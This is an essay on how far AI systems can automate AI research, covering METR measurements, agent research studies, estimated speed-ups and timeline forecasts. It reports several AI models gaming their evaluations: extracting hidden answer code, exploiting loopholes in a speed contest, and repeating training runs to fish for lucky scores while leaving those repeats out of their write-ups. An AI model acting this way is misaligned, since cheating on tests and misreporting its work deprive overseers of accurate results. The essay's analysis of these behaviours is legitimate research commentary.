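Agents can now complete much longer tasks. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that METR's measure of task length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, six hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

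The measure has since become harder to use. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. They detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model they had run with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Speed contests, in which the aim is to train a small neural network to a fixed standard as fast as possible, allow AI systems to be compared directly with human record holders. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Anthropic's Fable cut the record for one image classifier from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it. Fable also exploited loopholes in the task, so people had to regrade its solution to find the real gain of 7.6%. According to *An apple picking model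 for AI R&D*, people made a larger gain in a similar contest for language models in October 2024, when a new training method called Muon cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, or by 21%. Large gains may have been easier to find then, since contestants had done less to optimise the program.

OpenAI has given its models larger tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* (2026) reports that Sol needed only a brief prompt to find training settings, choose chips and run the script for the later stage of Luna's training. Running a training script is useful, but it does not require inventing a better way to train. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

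### Developers and scientists who use AI

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

That result is now out of date. In METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, although the uncertainty range for each estimate included zero. The newer data probably understate the benefit, because some programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. That problem led METR to redesign the experiment.

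The gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured still matters, because companies often estimate their own speed-up by asking staff. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on such a survey in a risk report, citing the small sample, the way the company framed the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but that does not make their research several times as fast. Kwa argues that if coding used to take half of researchers' time, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and researchers may be able to replace some careful thinking with many quick attempts. But there is evidence of a bottleneck in ordinary software. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October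 study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

Scientists describe a similar problem. For *AI in Science*, published in September 2026, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, this would raise output by about a fifth if they used the saved time equally well. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing. In AI research, a shortage of chips for experiments could similarly delay testing.

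### Open-ended research

A contest with a fixed score doesn't test much of what researchers do, including choosing a hypothesis and deciding to abandon it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables expects. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' original authors graded the agents' work.

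Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, further credit for chips and full internet access. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

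The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had identified many of the same faults before the deadline, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

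*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether AI can invent a training method as good as a recent human one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper on that method, each had to beat a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

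On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure was only 15% at similar training times, counting only legitimate improvements. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models then overstated their results. When they made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, so that random variation could make a useless method look better. The best score from ten runs of the same method is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Researchers would have to check all such work carefully, which would use up some of the time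 that AI saves.

The human method was probably in the newer models' training data, so they could not take the same test. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result. The difficulty therefore lies in carrying out an idea as well as having one.

These two studies lack a human control group. They compare agents with human projects that had already produced a good paper, and many competent researchers would also fail if given the same question and a week. Three questions are also too few to estimate a success rate. But a lack of time does not explain why agents stopped with money left and a paper they judged inadequate, or why they tried to get good scores by luck. Those are failures of judgement that more computing power would not necessarily correct.

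In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### Mathematics and computer science

AI has had much greater success with problems where a proof settles whether an idea works. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the shortest total length that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. The computer scientist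 Scott Aaronson discussed the result on his blog that month, and says that such use of AI has become standard.

AI systems can therefore produce original ideas of the highest quality, although the agents in the two studies of AI research did not. This may be because GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than the models in those studies, or because mathematics is better suited to AI, since testing an idea needs no expensive training runs and a correct proof shows that the result was not luck. A faster network algorithm does little to improve the AI that found it. For Good's argument, the important question is whether the same inventiveness extends to designing AI systems. Epoch AI's test could not answer that for GPT-6 Astra, because the model had already learned the method.

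### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR assessed overall progress at Anthropic rather than performance on chosen tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Using the company's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, they estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

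Other ways of analysing the data give speed-up factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. If AI's share is less than half, as Tadepalli calculates, the figure is below 1.5.

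Even the lower figure would exceed the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that Greenblatt had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers far more than twofold. Better software and more training compute both contribute to capability. If they contributed equally and only software sped up, software progress would have to triple for total progress to double. Software progress depends on both researchers and experiments. If these are equally important and the number of experiments does not change, software progress grows with the square root of researchers' speed, so they would have to work nine times as fast to triple it. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra puts the required speedup at four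 to nine times initially and about ten times now, because the easiest ideas have already been found.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the calculated figure, but the agreement adds only modest support, because the calculation depends on assumed shares for labour and computing power, and METR's own trial showed that people can badly misjudge their speed.

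Progress can double in speed without speeding itself up. But Cotra's argument implies that AI must contribute more and more to hold the new pace, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner while the human workforce keeps growing at its old rate. If progress stayed at twice its old pace, AI's help would be growing just fast enough to offset the harder problems. For progress to speed itself up, AI's help would have to grow faster than that without extra people or chips.

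The published evidence does not show which of these is happening. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. As nostalgebraist argued, the scores of released models fit a single jump followed by steady progress.

Anthropic's policy sets a warning threshold, which is crossed when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automating research is a plausible cause. In August the company said in the public version of a report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The measurements are too uncertain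 for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter scientifically. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved their forecasts much earlier based on METR's assessment. Their main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, defined as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Such a system would have the design ability that Good's argument requires, even if it did not surpass people at every intellectual activity.

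They estimate the date in several ways. Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own reports. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model had given the observed 1.7 a chance of less than 4%. An error that large is a reason to revise the model, but also to doubt its new dates.

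The group had already changed its forecasts once in 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports much longer timelines. In April and May, the institute asked experts and superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, when an AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens within the century.

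| Forecasters | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
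| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |

Timing explains part of the gap, since the panel answered before METR's assessment and the minimum spanning tree algorithm. The panel's milestone is also much broader than AI research, and one difficult occupation would be enough to delay it. But definitions cannot explain most of the disagreement, because Lifland and colleagues give a similarly broad milestone a substantial chance of arriving before 2028. Their dates fall within the window Vinge set in 1993, which closes in 2030, while the panel's fall about two decades after it.

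FutureSearch (2026) made a narrower forecast that should be easier to check. It gives about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report by the end of 2027 that a model has crossed one of its thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model had reached neither threshold.

The panel's dates are difficult to reconcile with even a constant pace of progress across the industry at twice the old rate. The 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would then bring as much progress as 48 years at the old rate. Someone who accepts METR's estimate and still expects 2050 must think that the faster pace will not last, that it will not spread beyond Anthropic, or that the remaining occupations require far more progress than benchmarks suggest. Expecting 2027 requires thinking that the failures of judgement in the summer's research tests will disappear within about a year.
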